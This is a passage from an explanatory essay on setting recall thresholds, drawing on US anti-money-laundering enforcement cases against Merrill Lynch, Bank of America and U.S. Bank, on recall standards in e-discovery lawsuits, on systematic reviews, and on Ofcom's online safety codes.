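An organisation that sets its threshold this way is responding to the danger of a fine rather than the danger of money laundering. Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell (2006), in *A theory of risk colonization*, use "societal risk" for threats to members of society and their environment, such as money laundering. They use "institutional risk" for threats to regulators, or to the legitimacy of their rules and methods. They argue that regulation inevitably fails sometimes, and that demands for transparency and accountability expose those failures.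 Each exposed failure threatens the regulator, which then starts to manage the threat to itself alongside the original danger.

Their theory is about regulators, but a bank that must look for launderers for the state is in a similar position. Power (2004), in *The Risk Management of Everything*, describes the same shift in private firms. Auditors used to think of risk mainly as the chance that a company's accounts contained a serious misstatement, which Power calls the primary risk. They came to include a secondary risk, the chance that they would lose money or reputation themselves.

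The objection to thresholds based on penalties is that organisations end up protecting themselves instead of the public. Power argues that this is rational for each firm or professional, because blame is harmful and nobody gains by being the first to stop. But the damage is collective, and in Power's example, university references became so bland that employers hired consultants to check candidates. Power also notes that the press expected accountants and lawyers to file "defensive" money-laundering reports.

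Rothstein (2006), in the London School of Economics magazine article *Colonised by Risk*, adds that organisations can misjudge the threat to themselves. Local councils took down hanging baskets that had caused no accidents, and caesarean rates rose even though legal claims against the health service had fallen. *Managing societal and institutional risk in child protection* (2009) describes a more serious case. It argues that the child protection system came to put institutional risks first and formalised front-line work so that others could audit it. The resulting picture of good practice left out important parts of the job and was not tied to any measure of children's safety. These arguments and examples don't show how often self-protection harms the public.

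The invented penalty can put the organisation's interests in conflict with the public's. Suppose each miss does $2,500 of harm to the public. Of the four thresholds, 0.02 then gives the lowest combined cost of reviews and harm. But the penalty leads the organisation to choose 0.001, where it spends another $200,000 to prevent $20,000 of harm. If each miss instead does $50,000 of harm, lowering the threshold from 0.02 to 0.001 prevents $400,000 of harm, and the same threshold is best for both the organisation and the public.

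Defenders of penalties can reply that, without the threat of a fine, an organisation that bears none of the harm from laundering has no financial reason to review anything. Rothstein accepts that managing institutional risk can improve the management of societal risk, for example when it pushes regulators towards sounder decisions. Whether it does so depends largely on the design of the penalty.

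Congress requires FinCEN to consider that firms are spending private money for a public as well as a private benefit. FinCEN says it does not want "paper programs" that appear to meet the requirements but don't detect crime, and under its proposal examiners would check whether banks put resources where their programmes say they will. The proposal would also ignore isolated failures, which would give banks less reason to spend heavily on preventing the last few misses.

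A single large penalty with a sharp limit gives an organisation at 70% recall no reason to try for 80% if it would pay the same penalty at either level. A fine for each miss, equal to the harm, would solve this by making C fixed again, so the cheapest threshold for the organisation would also be the cheapest for society. But someone would have to estimate the harm from an undetected laundered payment and the number of such payments.

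Penalties based on knowledge can also discourage firms from looking for misses. A bank that samples items below its threshold may find misses that it then has to deal with. The "should know" standard and the proposal's requirement for independent testing make deliberate ignorance less attractive.

Publicity can also move a threshold. In *Stabilisation of the Statutory Child Protection Response*, Mansell examines how New Zealand's child protection agency decided which reports of abuse to pursue. The evidence suggested that public reaction to missed cases, especially child deaths, was the main influence on the agency's threshold from 1994 to 2004. Families who went through needless investigations attracted much less attention. After a death, the agency would come under pressure to lower its threshold, then to raise it again once the extra cases had accumulated. Mansell proposes that the agency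 openly choose a level of assurance, measure both kinds of error and defend the choice when a case goes wrong.

That is close to a recall target, and stating one openly is politically difficult. In *Response to "Stabilisation of the Statutory Child Protection Response"* (2006), Munro doubted that society was ready for a blunt statement about an acceptable level of deaths, while agreeing that people knew too little about the harm done by intrusive investigations. A bank faces a milder version of this problem. A memo justifying a 98% target is evidence of a reasoned choice, but it also records that the bank expected to miss ten positives a year.

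### When the loss is legitimacy

Some institutions face no fine for a miss but depend on people accepting their decisions as fair. In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) studied one such institution, a national funding programme in India. The programme had received 959 research proposals, and a screening committee had sent 323 (34%) on to expert reviewers. They tested how well two automated systems would have reproduced the committee's choices.

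One system searched for keywords that specialists had chosen to reflect the programme's preference for policy research over technology research. The other gave each proposal's objectives to a large language model and asked for a yes or no on whether they fitted the programme's themes. Fixed rules also excluded any proposal containing certain out-of-scope phrases.

| | Keyword rules | Language model |
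| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposals passed to experts | 370 | 244 |
| Committee's choices among them | 255 | 148 |
| Committee's choices excluded | 68 | 175 |
| False alarms | 115 | 96 |
| Recall | 78.95% | 45.82% |
| Precision | 68.92% | 60.66% |

Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that recall matters most at this stage, because the author of an excluded proposal gets no substantive assessment. They regard this as a loss of scientific opportunity and a threat to the legitimacy of the process. By this standard, the language model did very badly. About one in four of the proposals it excluded was one the committee wanted, so relying on it would make sense only if the agency considered losing such a proposal less harmful than doing about four extra expert reviews. For the keyword rules, the figure is about nine reviews.

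The evidence is too weak to support the study's conclusion that keyword tools may be a more reliable basis for screening than general-purpose language models. The paper doesn't name the language model, so nobody can repeat the test or find out whether a newer one would do better. The model also produced no scores, and nobody tuned a threshold for either system. The study therefore compared only one setting of each, and the language model's was much stricter.

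A looser setting would probably have narrowed the gap without closing it. To match the keyword rules' recall at the same workload, the language model would have had to pass another 126 proposals, with 107 of the committee's choices among them, a precision of 85%. Its precision on the proposals it accepted was only 61%. If the next 126 had the same precision, a generous assumption because the model had rejected them, its recall would have reached about 69%.

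The exclusion rules complicate this estimate because they may have removed good proposals that the model would have accepted, and the paper doesn't count how many. It also describes no separate set of proposals for testing the keyword lists, so the lists may fit these 959 proposals better than they would fit others. The results are good evidence against this combination of prompt and exclusion rules, but weak evidence about language models in general.

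"Recall" here also means agreement with the screening committee. The committee had only sent the 323 proposals on for expert review, although the paper sometimes describes them as ones that experts judged fundable. Some would have failed that review, and the committee may have rejected other proposals that deserved funding.

The retrospective study measured errors but not applicants' trust, so it can't show how much legitimacy an agency would lose by excluding 175 proposals instead of 68. It argues for keyword rules partly because officials can trace each decision to particular words and correct the list. That would help an agency answer a complaint, but the agency would still have excluded 21% of the proposals its own committee wanted.

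## What has happened to institutions that set the threshold too high?

US regulators have penalised several banks and brokers for leaving suspicious activity uninvestigated, and in a few of the published cases the cause was a score threshold or a limit that had the same effect. The clearest case is Merrill Lynch, a brokerage owned by Bank of America, because the regulator's findings are almost entirely about the threshold.

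### The cut-off of 20 at Merrill Lynch

Merrill has to file suspicious activity reports (SARs) under much the same rule as a bank. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US brokers, found that it failed to file many of them between April 2020 and September 2024. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), Merrill relied on its parent's monitoring programme, which used software called Event Processor. The process had five steps:

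1. Automated systems and employees reported potentially suspicious "events".
2. Event Processor combined related events into groups and gave each group a risk score.
3. A group that scored 20 or more became a case, and investigators looked at it.
4. A group that scored less than 20 waited, and its score could rise if new related events came in.
5. After 13 months, events that had not become part of a case "retired" without any investigation. Any newer events in the group formed a new one.

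Employees' referrals went into the same groups, so they could also expire unread if the score stayed low. The 13-month limit also helped offenders who spaced out their activity. Suppose each event adds six points (the SEC doesn't give the real scale) and a customer does something suspicious every five months. No 13-month period contains more than three events, so the score never passes 18 and nobody investigates.

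Bank of America and Merrill regularly sampled groups below the threshold of 20 to estimate their "SAR yield", the share that would lead to a SAR if investigated. From April 2020 at the latest, the samples showed high yields for certain groups below 20, in some instances higher than the yields for groups at or above 20. The threshold stayed at 20 until December 2023.

The uninvestigated activity involved hundreds of millions of dollars. It included large round-number transfers, cash transactions that looked like structuring, and activity in the accounts of people named in earlier SARs. Merrill paid $7.5 million and accepted a censure, without admitting the findings. The SEC took into account that the bank had lowered the threshold and reviewed old groups, which led Merrill to file numerous late SARs. This was the third SEC action against Merrill over unfiled SARs, after those in 2017 and July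 2023.

The SEC's legal reasoning matters to anyone who samples below a threshold. Merrill's investigators had never looked at these transactions, but a broker must also report transactions that it merely has reason to suspect. According to the SEC, the sampling results gave Merrill at least a reason to suspect that certain low-scoring groups would lead to SARs. A broker can find out which groups to report by investigating them, which is the obvious answer to any objection that a yield of, say, 30% doesn't identify them. Merrill settled, so no court tested the argument. The SEC also called the violation wilful, which here means only that Merrill knew what it was doing.

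Merrill used its parent's system but remained fully responsible for its own filings. A firm that buys its scores from a vendor would probably be fully responsible for its filings too.

### Why a lower threshold doesn't repair a bad ranking

A threshold is useful only if the items above it are more likely to be positives than the items below it. If some types of item below the threshold are positive more often than the items above it, the score has ranked them wrongly. Elkan's advice to test different thresholds against real outcomes doesn't help much here, because it depends on the ranking being right.

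Suppose, for example, that a broker spends $50 investigating each group that scores 20 or more, and that its scores are too low for customers who have already been the subject of a SAR.

| Groups | Number | Would lead to a SAR | Yield | Review cost per SAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score of 20 or more | 2,000 | 300 | 15% | $333 |
| Score of 10 to 19, customer has an earlier SAR | 500 | 125 | 25% | $200 |
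| Score of 10 to 19, all other customers | 9,500 | 95 | 1% | $5,000 |

Lowering the threshold to 10 adds 10,000 reviews and finds 220 more positives, at an average of $2,273 each, slightly below the assumed $2,500 cost of a miss. The broker could find 125 of the 220 by sending only the 500 underrated groups to investigators, which would cost $25,000. The other 9,500 reviews cost $475,000 and prevent $237,500 of losses. It would be better to correct the score, or to add a rule that sends this type of customer to an investigator whatever the score.

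This kind of error is easy to overlook because the groups that score 10 to 19 have a combined yield of 2.2%, far below the 15% above the threshold. A simple random sample of them would make the threshold look fine. The problem shows up only when someone breaks the results down by type.

Lowering the threshold can still be a sensible stopgap, because it takes effect at once, while a new score takes time to build and test. Small samples can also produce an inversion by chance. The SEC gives no sample sizes or exact yields, but it found high yields below the line for more than four years, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

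More charitably, Event Processor's points may have measured how serious or extensive the activity was, and a bank may reasonably want investigators to start with the most serious cases. That would justify using the score to order the queue, but not to decide which cases nobody will ever look at, because the bank must report suspicious activity of $5,000 or more, serious or not.

The SEC doesn't describe Event Processor as machine learning, and the points may have come from fixed rules. A trained model can make the same mistake, though. If its training data consist of cases that investigators opened, and they never opened a case on some type of activity, the data contain no confirmed positives of that type and the model has little chance to learn that it matters.

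### Bank of America's larger penalties

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, identified the threshold problem before the SEC did. In its *Consent Order* of December 2024, the OCC found that Bank of America had a "systemic failure" to ensure that its monitoring system had appropriate thresholds for turning alerts into investigations, and that the bank had devoted too few resources to those investigations. The description fits Event Processor, although the OCC doesn't name the software. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings and was not fined at that stage, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofA Reaches Anti-Money-Laundering Consent Agreement With OCC* (2024).

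The order required Bank of America to document how it sets and adjusts its thresholds, test them periodically and have someone independent validate them. Its board had to receive a written report on every instance in which something such as a threshold kept potentially suspicious activity from further review. The bank also had to record the key facts behind each decision not to file a SAR, which goes beyond FinCEN's current guidance for banks in general. An outside consultant had to review earlier activity for unreported cases, and the OCC could widen that review as it saw fit.

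The fines followed in October 2026. FinCEN fined the bank $1.2 billion but counted a $750 million OCC penalty towards that amount, so the two penalties cost the bank $1.2 billion in total (*OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty*, 2026). The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces US sanctions, settled separately for $11.6 million.

These penalties cover much more than thresholds. The OCC found that the bank had known for years that it was failing to pass potentially suspicious activity to investigators, and was still failing to do so more than a year after the 2024 order, so the lower threshold of December 2023 evidently hadn't solved the problem. But the OCC also cited poorly trained staff, weak auditing and a gap in the monitoring of trade-based money laundering, and *OCC Fines Bank of America $750M and American Express $350M* (2026) adds wires that carried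 inaccurate sender names. FinCEN's case included poor checks on accounts held for foreign banks and more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions that the bank reported late. In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty*, the bank admitted violations between January 2018 and July 2025.

None of the agencies divided its penalty among these failures, so the share due to thresholds is unknown. The SEC's $7.5 million is the only one of these amounts that a regulator tied mainly to a threshold, and it covers only the brokerage. Using $1.2 billion as the cost of a badly placed threshold overstates that cost, probably by a lot.

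The OFAC settlement is closer to a price per error. It covered 475 apparent violations, or about $24,000 each. *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion* (2026) lists poor "sanctions alert calibration" among the failures that let people under sanctions make payments and withdraw money. "Calibration" here seems to mean how the bank tuned its alerts, not whether its scores matched observed frequencies. The other failures included outdated watchlists and human error, so the $24,000 figure averages quite different mistakes.

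In its defence, the bank said it had invested billions in compliance and was "far along" in fixing the problems, according to Akiva's *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*. It expected the penalties to reduce its third-quarter earnings by about 17 cents a share.

### Alert caps at U.S. Bank

U.S. Bank limited its alerts to what its staff could handle. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty*, the bank's monitoring software ran 22 queries, or rules that search transactions for warning signs. From at least 2009 until July 2014, the bank configured the system to produce a certain number of alerts each month, and it capped the alerts from the six queries that produced the most. A cap works like the fixed quota of reviews discussed earlier, so the effective threshold rises whenever suspicious activity increases.

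From 2007 the bank tested samples of the alerts that fell just below these limits. In November 2011 its staff concluded that, on average, 50% of the transactions they had reviewed in the past year's tests had led to a SAR. Leaving such alerts unreviewed implies that a miss costs only twice as much as a review, or $2,000 even if a full investigation costs $1,000.

Lowering the limits would have been a good fix, because one SAR for every two extra reviews was worth having whether or not the ranking was good. FinCEN doesn't report what share of the alerts above the caps led to SARs, so we can't tell how good the ranking was. Some employees wanted to lower the limits, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead.

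Senior staff knew the risk they were taking. The bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned in 2009 that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the tests should lead to more reviews, and described the staff as "stretched dangerously thin". The OCC warned the bank several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. In 2013 employees listed the caps as a weakness in a presentation for the chief executive, and the chief compliance officer removed the references. An internal memo from the same year described the programme as an attempt to use "smoke and mirrors" on the OCC.

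The bank also lacked an independent check on its monitoring software. The OCC found in 2008 that nobody had properly validated the software. By the OCC's next review in 2010, someone had validated it, but that person was also responsible for running the system.

The caps were only one of several ways in which activity escaped review:

| What kept activity from a reviewer | What later reviews found |
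| --- | --- |
| Suppressed alerts, including those above the caps' limits | 1,528 late SARs on more than $318 million, mostly from six-month periods in 2013 and 2014 |
| No new alert on an account within 90 days of the last one | About 6,888 "productive" alerts suppressed, in a limited review of three queries |
| Unread alerts on wire transfers | Fewer than 100 customers reviewed in June 2013, out of more than 57,000 with alerts (some perhaps counted twice) |
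| No automated monitoring of non-customers who sent cash through a money transmitter | More than $12 million in suspicious transactions over six months |
| Failure to identify high-risk customers | More than 136 late SARs |

A lower threshold would have helped with only some of these. The 90-day rule blocked new alerts no matter how suspicious the activity was, even if the previous alert had led to a SAR. The money-transmitter customers never entered the system, so they had no score. The system did flag the customers in the wire alerts, but the bank left nearly all of those alerts unread. A bank's software can therefore have high measured recall even if reviewers never open most of the items it flags.

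After searching only part of the period, U.S. Bank filed more than 2,000 late SARs on transactions worth over $700 million. FinCEN fined the bank $185 million in 2018.

### What the bank saved by not looking

FinCEN concluded that U.S. Bank kept the caps because they let it hire fewer people. For much of the period, the bank had between 25 and 30 investigators. It paid them below-market salaries, and competitors were hiring them away. If another 30 would have cost $100,000 a year each, not hiring them saved the bank $15 million over five years, about 8% of the FinCEN penalty. On those figures, the caps made financial sense only if the chance of such a penalty was below 8%. Thirty more investigators might not have been enough, and the calculation excludes every other consequence of getting caught.

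Bank of America, Merrill and U.S. Bank all had to go back through activity they had skipped, so their costs included at least some of the missing reviews.

The threshold formula can take this into account. Let q be the chance that the organisation later has to review an item it skipped, and let m be the cost of that late review as a multiple of the normal cost, c. Skipping an item now has an expected cost of p × C + q × m × c. Comparing that with the cost of flagging it gives

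p > c × (1 − q × m) / (r × C)

If a review costs $50, a miss costs $2,500 and reviewers make no mistakes, the original threshold is 0.02. It falls to 0.012 if there is a 20% chance of a look-back (q = 0.2) and late reviews cost twice as much (m = 2). If q × m reaches 1, skipping a review saves nothing on average, even for items that are almost certainly harmless.

Nobody knows q in advance, and the threshold affects it. A bank whose own samples show a 50% yield just below the threshold should assume a much higher chance of a look-back than one whose samples show 0.5%.

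### A fine for one executive

In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the bank's violations. FinCEN held that both his subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps.

The cost formula assumes that a single decision-maker pays for both reviews and misses. In a large bank, a manager who keeps the review team small can show the saving in this year's budget, while shareholders pay most of the penalty years later. U.S. Bank had $452 billion in assets in 2017, so a $185 million penalty was about 0.04% of them. A $450,000 fine is much smaller, but a person who had some control over the threshold has to pay it.

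LaFontaine's case shows that an individual official can be penalized for an institution's misses, and that the official's exposure depends heavily on what colleagues put in writing. One fine doesn't show how often this happens, and most of the penalties described here fell on firms.

### Automated closing at a New York bank

The most recent case about triage itself involves a much smaller institution, Community Federal Savings Bank in Woodhaven, New York. In May, the OCC (2026) announced a consent order against the bank for failures in its anti-money-laundering programme, including a violation of the SAR rule. The bank's size and payment processing had grown significantly since 2020, partly through cross-border business, according to Willkie's *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026). One of the OCC's concerns was that automated triage closed a very high percentage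 of the bank's alerts. The OCC's notice does not mention a fine.

Automated triage of this kind adds a second threshold. The first determines which transactions raise an alert in the monitoring system, and the second determines which of those alerts a person sees. The fractions kept at each step multiply, so if the first step catches 98% of positives and the second keeps 95% of those, only 93.1% reach a reviewer.

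Most alerts are false alarms, and the purpose of triage software is to close them, so a high closure rate isn't a fault in itself. But the rate can't safely exceed the share of alerts that are harmless, which is one minus their precision. In the invented organisation, a threshold of 0.001 flags 6,000 items, of which 5,502 are harmless. Software that made no mistakes could therefore close up to 91.7% of the flagged items without losing a positive. Any higher closure rate must include some positives.

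Someone has to review a sample of the closed alerts to check that the software is closing the right ones, because a rate below the limit doesn't prove that it is. Closed alerts may also be more misleading than transactions that never raised an alert, because the bank can count them in its figures as finished work.

### Can the orders reveal an acceptable miss rate?

Bank of America, Merrill and U.S. Bank all knew that suspicious activity was getting past them and left the problem uncorrected for years. That fits FinCEN's stated policy of pursuing systemic failures rather than isolated ones. The published findings on Community Federal are too brief to show what its managers knew.

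The pattern may also reflect what regulators can prove. Suppose 100 banks miss the same share of positives, and 50 of them review samples of the items that score below their thresholds. A regulator who needs evidence of wilfulness will find it most easily in the files of those 50. The published cases would then mostly involve banks that knew about their misses.

FinCEN treated U.S. Bank's decision to stop testing as part of the misconduct, which suggests that a bank is not safer if it avoids testing. In civil cases under the Bank Secrecy Act, wilfulness includes reckless disregard and wilful blindness, so the government doesn't have to prove that a bank knew. The OCC also criticised Bank of America's auditors for missing long-standing problems that examiners later found.

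None of these regulators published a recall figure. To calculate U.S. Bank's recall, one would need to know how many SARs it had filed on time for the same activity and how many positives the look-back missed. Assuming the look-back missed none, recall with 1,528 late reports was about 87% if the bank had filed 10,000 on time and about 66% if it had filed 3,000. The 50% yield covers only the alerts just below the limits, so it can't be used to estimate how many positives lay further down.

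The record lacks the banks that would be most useful for comparison. Some banks presumably sample items below their thresholds, act on what they find and still miss a few per cent of positives. If examiners are satisfied with them, no enforcement order is published and their miss rates stay private.

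## How much recall do courts, regulators and research bodies ask for?

US judges have accepted recall of roughly 70% to 85% from companies that use software to search their files for a lawsuit. People who review medical research usually aim for 95% to 99%. US bank regulators and Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, set no figure.

This pattern seems to depend on who can check for misses and who pays for extra review. The severity of a miss doesn't explain it, because failing to detect an image of child abuse is surely worse than failing to hand over an email.

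| Field | Recall asked for | Who can check for misses | Who pays for extra review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US lawsuits | Usually 70% to 85%, decided case by case | The opposing side, if the parties agree or a judge orders it | Normally the side that holds the documents |
| Medical evidence reviews | 95% to 99%, by convention | Other researchers, who can search the same databases | The review team |
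| UK online safety | No figure | Almost nobody outside the service | The service |
| US banking | No figure | Examiners, and investigators who trace the money later | The bank |

### The duty to search in a lawsuit

In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Documents that answer a demand are called "responsive", and these are the positives. Large companies hold far more email than lawyers can read, and many use technology-assisted review (TAR). Lawyers mark some documents as responsive or not, and software learns from those decisions and ranks the rest. In the newer form of TAR, the software keeps re-ranking as reviewers work down the list. The reviewers stop once they are finding few responsive documents, and the remaining documents go unread.

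The federal rules require a reasonable search at a cost proportionate to the needs of the case. Judges weigh the likely benefit of more documents against the expense, considering the money at stake and each side's resources. They don't demand perfection, and Mitchell (2020), in *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc*, found no case in which a court had required 100% recall from a party using technology-assisted review (TAR).

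### The sampling test in the Broiler Chicken case

Gilbert (2018), in *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information*, laid down a detailed test of recall for a price-fixing case in the chicken industry. Each party that used TAR had to check its own review in five steps:

1. Sort the documents into those the review found responsive, those a person marked as non-responsive, and those the software kept from human review.
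2. Draw random samples of 500, 500 and 2,000 from the three groups.
3. Mix the 3,000 documents and have a lawyer who knows the case mark them again, without knowing which group each came from.
4. Scale up the results to estimate how many responsive documents each group holds.
5. Give the other side the results, with a copy of every responsive document that the review had missed, unless it is privileged.

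Here is how the arithmetic works for an invented company with 200,000 documents:

| Group | Documents | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found responsive | 12,000 | 450 of 500 | 10,800 |
| Dismissed by a person | 28,000 | 25 of 500 | 1,400 |
| Excluded by the software | 160,000 | 20 of 2,000 | 1,600 |

The review found 10,800 of an estimated 13,800 responsive documents, a recall of 78%. The software's own recall was 88%, since it passed 12,200 responsive documents to reviewers, who dismissed 1,400 of them. Gilbert's test measures the combined recall of the software and reviewers, so a figure of 75% in a lawsuit isn't directly comparable with 95% for software alone.

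According to the order, recall of about 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but isn't a pass mark. A review with lower recall might be adequate, and one with higher recall might not be, depending on which documents it missed. The parties had to consider whether those documents were new and important or mostly repeated what the other side already had, which recall doesn't measure.

The test also measures recall only within the set of documents that reaches review. If a company first uses keywords that catch 80% of responsive documents, and its review then finds 80% of those, it has found 64% of the total, but the test will show 80%.

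### Who paid for recall in Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems

Larry Lawson, a former chief executive of the aircraft-parts maker Spirit AeroSystems, sued Spirit for stopping his retirement pay. Spirit argued that his involvement with Arconic broke a non-compete agreement, so the case depended partly on whether the two companies were in the same business. Lawson's search terms, which included common aviation words such as "nut", matched about 322,000 documents, of which only 3.3% were responsive.

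Spirit planned to stop at 65% recall, but Lawson wanted the 75% to 85% that he considered typical. Spirit estimated that getting to 85% could cost up to another $35,000. It agreed to 80% and eventually reached 85%. Lawson then asked for about 800 more documents that first-level reviewers had already marked as responsive.

Mitchell refused, reasoning that published guidance suggested 75% to 85% recall was appropriate in many cases and that Lawson was in effect demanding 100%. The second point overstates the demand. On Spirit's figures, it had produced 9,128 of about 10,600 responsive documents, so adding all 800 would have raised recall to about 93%.

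The 800 remaining documents weren't especially expensive either. Spirit had spent about $600,000 on the TAR process, or $66 for each responsive document produced. It estimated that a second review and production of the 800 would cost $30,000 to $40,000, or $38 to $50 each, with the first review already paid for. The stronger reason for the decision was that the documents would probably add little, because Lawson already had thousands on the same question and didn't need a single "smoking gun" to prove his point.

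Mitchell drew the same conclusion from Lawson's refusal to pay the $40,000 himself. At least $39 million was in dispute, so the documents would have been worth $40,000 to Lawson if they raised his chance of winning by about a tenth of a percentage point. He may have expected the court to make Spirit pay, but his refusal still suggests that calling the documents "critical" was an exaggeration.

Normally, the party that holds the documents pays for the search. The other side then has little reason to stop asking for higher recall, and the paying party may not look hard for documents that could lose it the case. In a second *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc* order (2020), Mitchell shifted the cost of TAR to Lawson because Lawson had continued it after repeated samples showed how few documents were responsive. eDiscovery Today (2020) reported an eventual award of $754,029.46, and the district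 judge, Melgren (2020), upheld the cost shift. The committee that drafts the federal rules has warned against making such cost-shifting common, so most parties who ask for high recall still don't pay for it.

### Generative AI review

With generative AI, lawyers write a prompt describing what counts as responsive, and a language model applies the description to each document. *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) reports that *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, in July, was the first federal ruling to accept this method for final decisions on responsiveness. Peck, now at the law firm DLA Piper, wrote the first judicial opinion approving TAR, in 2012.

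LinkedIn narrowed its files with 25 keyword searches, then used a tool called Relativity aiR to review the remaining documents, and people checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked for error estimates, including the share of rejected documents that were relevant. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request because they hadn't shown a specific deficiency in LinkedIn's production. Beeler treated the tool as a form of technology-assisted review (TAR), and the New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) notes that the judge did not apply a heightened standard.

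The ruling sets no recall figure. It is also weak evidence that the tool found enough, because the plaintiffs never challenged its use. They needed to show a deficiency to get error estimates, which are the natural way to show one. They might still have managed it with, say, an email from another source that LinkedIn should have produced but hadn't. Such estimates aren't unusual. Relativity, which makes the tool, builds its validation around recall, precision and similar statistics.

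Parties can get more by negotiating. A week after *Schulte*, a judge in the same federal district entered an agreed protocol in *James v. Cerebras Systems*. The protocol, described in eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), requires a party using AI to disclose its prompts and sample the documents that the AI rejects. The title of Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) sums up the contrast between the two cases.

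The Cerebras protocol sets an expected limit of 3% on "elusion", the share of rejected documents that are responsive. A search can meet such a limit with very low recall when few documents are responsive. In Lawson's 322,000 documents, 3.3% were responsive, so rejecting all of them would have given elusion of 3.3%, only just over the limit. A search that found about 1,000 of the 10,600 responsive documents, and nothing else, would have met the limit with recall of 9%.

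A sample of rejected documents also doesn't show reviewers' mistakes. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that relying on such a sample can therefore overestimate recall, and recommends sampling all three groups, as Gilbert did. In the invented example above, elusion is only 1%. Someone who trusted the reviewers' decisions and sampled only the rejected documents would estimate recall at 88% instead of 78%.

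Other judges have been more willing to require validation. EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the judge in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a copyright case, wrote that the search protocol should "meaningfully address validation procedures". eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Judge John Bates sided with plaintiffs on the transparency and validation of TAR in a case about class-action settlements. Courts have long disagreed about how much a party must disclose about its TAR process, and Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* predicts that they will continue to disagree where no protocol settles the question.

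The clearest recall figures of 2026 come from cases that used the older kind of software. In an antitrust case against Zelis and several health insurers, the parties' *Joint Progress Report* (2026) sets out an agreed protocol that requires at least 70% recall and 60% precision for one form of TAR. For the continuously re-ranking form, reviewers may not stop until no more than 10% to 15% of the documents in the last batches, which must total at least 1,000 documents, are responsive. This amounts to a threshold of 0.10 to 0.15, which implies that a missed document costs about as much as seven to ten reviews. Boal (2026) noted in *Scheduling Order* that the parties had originally disagreed about validation but settled the matter before the hearing, so the 70% is a negotiated figure and not a judge's view of what the law requires.

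A recall target also depends on who defines a positive. The Federal Trade Commission wanted Uber to raise its recall target from 75% to 85% because it thought Uber would produce suspiciously few documents. Judge Thomas Hixson refused, mainly because Uber's deadline was 11 days away, according to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026). But he ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 documents that its reviewers had marked as non-responsive when they first trained the software.

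The sample was probably more useful to the FTC than an extra ten points of recall. If Uber's reviewers took too narrow a view of what was responsive, the software would learn the same view, and even 85% recall would be measured against the wrong set of documents.

### Why evidence reviewers ask for more

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug works, and often pools their results. Reviewers screen titles and abstracts first, then read the remaining papers in full. If they wrongly keep a paper at the first stage, they have one more to read, but if they wrongly exclude a study, they usually don't find it later. If 20 relevant trials exist, 90% recall misses two, which may change the pooled result if those two had unusual findings. Documents in a lawsuit repeat one another much more, so losing one in ten often matters less.

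That is the main case for aiming at 95% to 99% recall. The range is a convention, and researchers who test screening software commonly report how much reading it saves at 95% recall. Review teams also have some reason to follow the convention, because other researchers can search the same databases and publish what the review missed.

Cochrane, an international network that publishes reviews of health research, set a target of 99% recall for a classifier that recognises reports of randomised trials. It trained the classifier on about 280,000 records that volunteers had labelled, then used another 49,025 labelled records to find the threshold that met this target. Only about 8% of the records above that threshold were trials. In Cochrane's 2021 evaluation, the classifier recognised 99.5% of the trials included in Cochrane reviews (43,783 of 44,007).

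That result doesn't apply to screening in general, because whether a paper reports a randomised trial is a fairly narrow question, and few review teams have tens of thousands of labelled records with which to set a threshold. Cochrane's more recent guidance on AI doesn't set a universal recall figure. In a 2025 position statement with three other evidence-synthesis organisations, Cochrane holds authors responsible for their reviews whatever tools they use, and asks for human oversight and open reporting of any AI that makes or suggests judgements.

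### Why Ofcom and US bank regulators give no figure

Ofcom's first codes on illegal content, issued in December 2024, recommend that certain online services compare users' images with a database of known child abuse images. The matching software also catches altered copies, so each service has to decide how close a match must be. Ofcom asks for an appropriate balance between precision and recall, and lists three matters to take into account:

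- the risk of harm from such images on the service, including what the service knows about how common they are
- the share of detected images that turn out to be false alarms
- how well the service's other checks identify those false alarms.

A high risk favours recall, and many false alarms favour precision, though reliable human review can offset the false alarms. If moderators reliably recognise an innocent family photo before anyone suspends the account or calls the police, the service can use looser matching than one that acts automatically.

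A recall figure would be hard to enforce here. A service can test its software on altered copies of known images, but to learn how many images the software misses in use, someone would have to look through a sample of ordinary people's uploads. That would intrude on people's privacy in a way that sampling a company's email during a lawsuit mostly doesn't. There is also no opposing party with a right to demand the sample.

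US banking rules require a reasonably designed programme but set no minimum share of suspicious transactions that a bank must flag. Launderers hide what they do, so neither the bank nor its examiners know how many transactions should be flagged. A fixed target might also encourage banks to stop once they reached it, or to define "suspicious" narrowly so that measured recall looked high, which is close to the FTC's worry about Uber. Without a target, though, banks have to infer the acceptable level partly from penalties, which are a poor guide.

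A bank and its regulator could use the blind sampling from the Broiler Chicken case without adopting its recall range of 70% to 80%. That range comes from litigation, where documents are often redundant and the opposing party can argue about what is missing.

### Is human review a fair standard?

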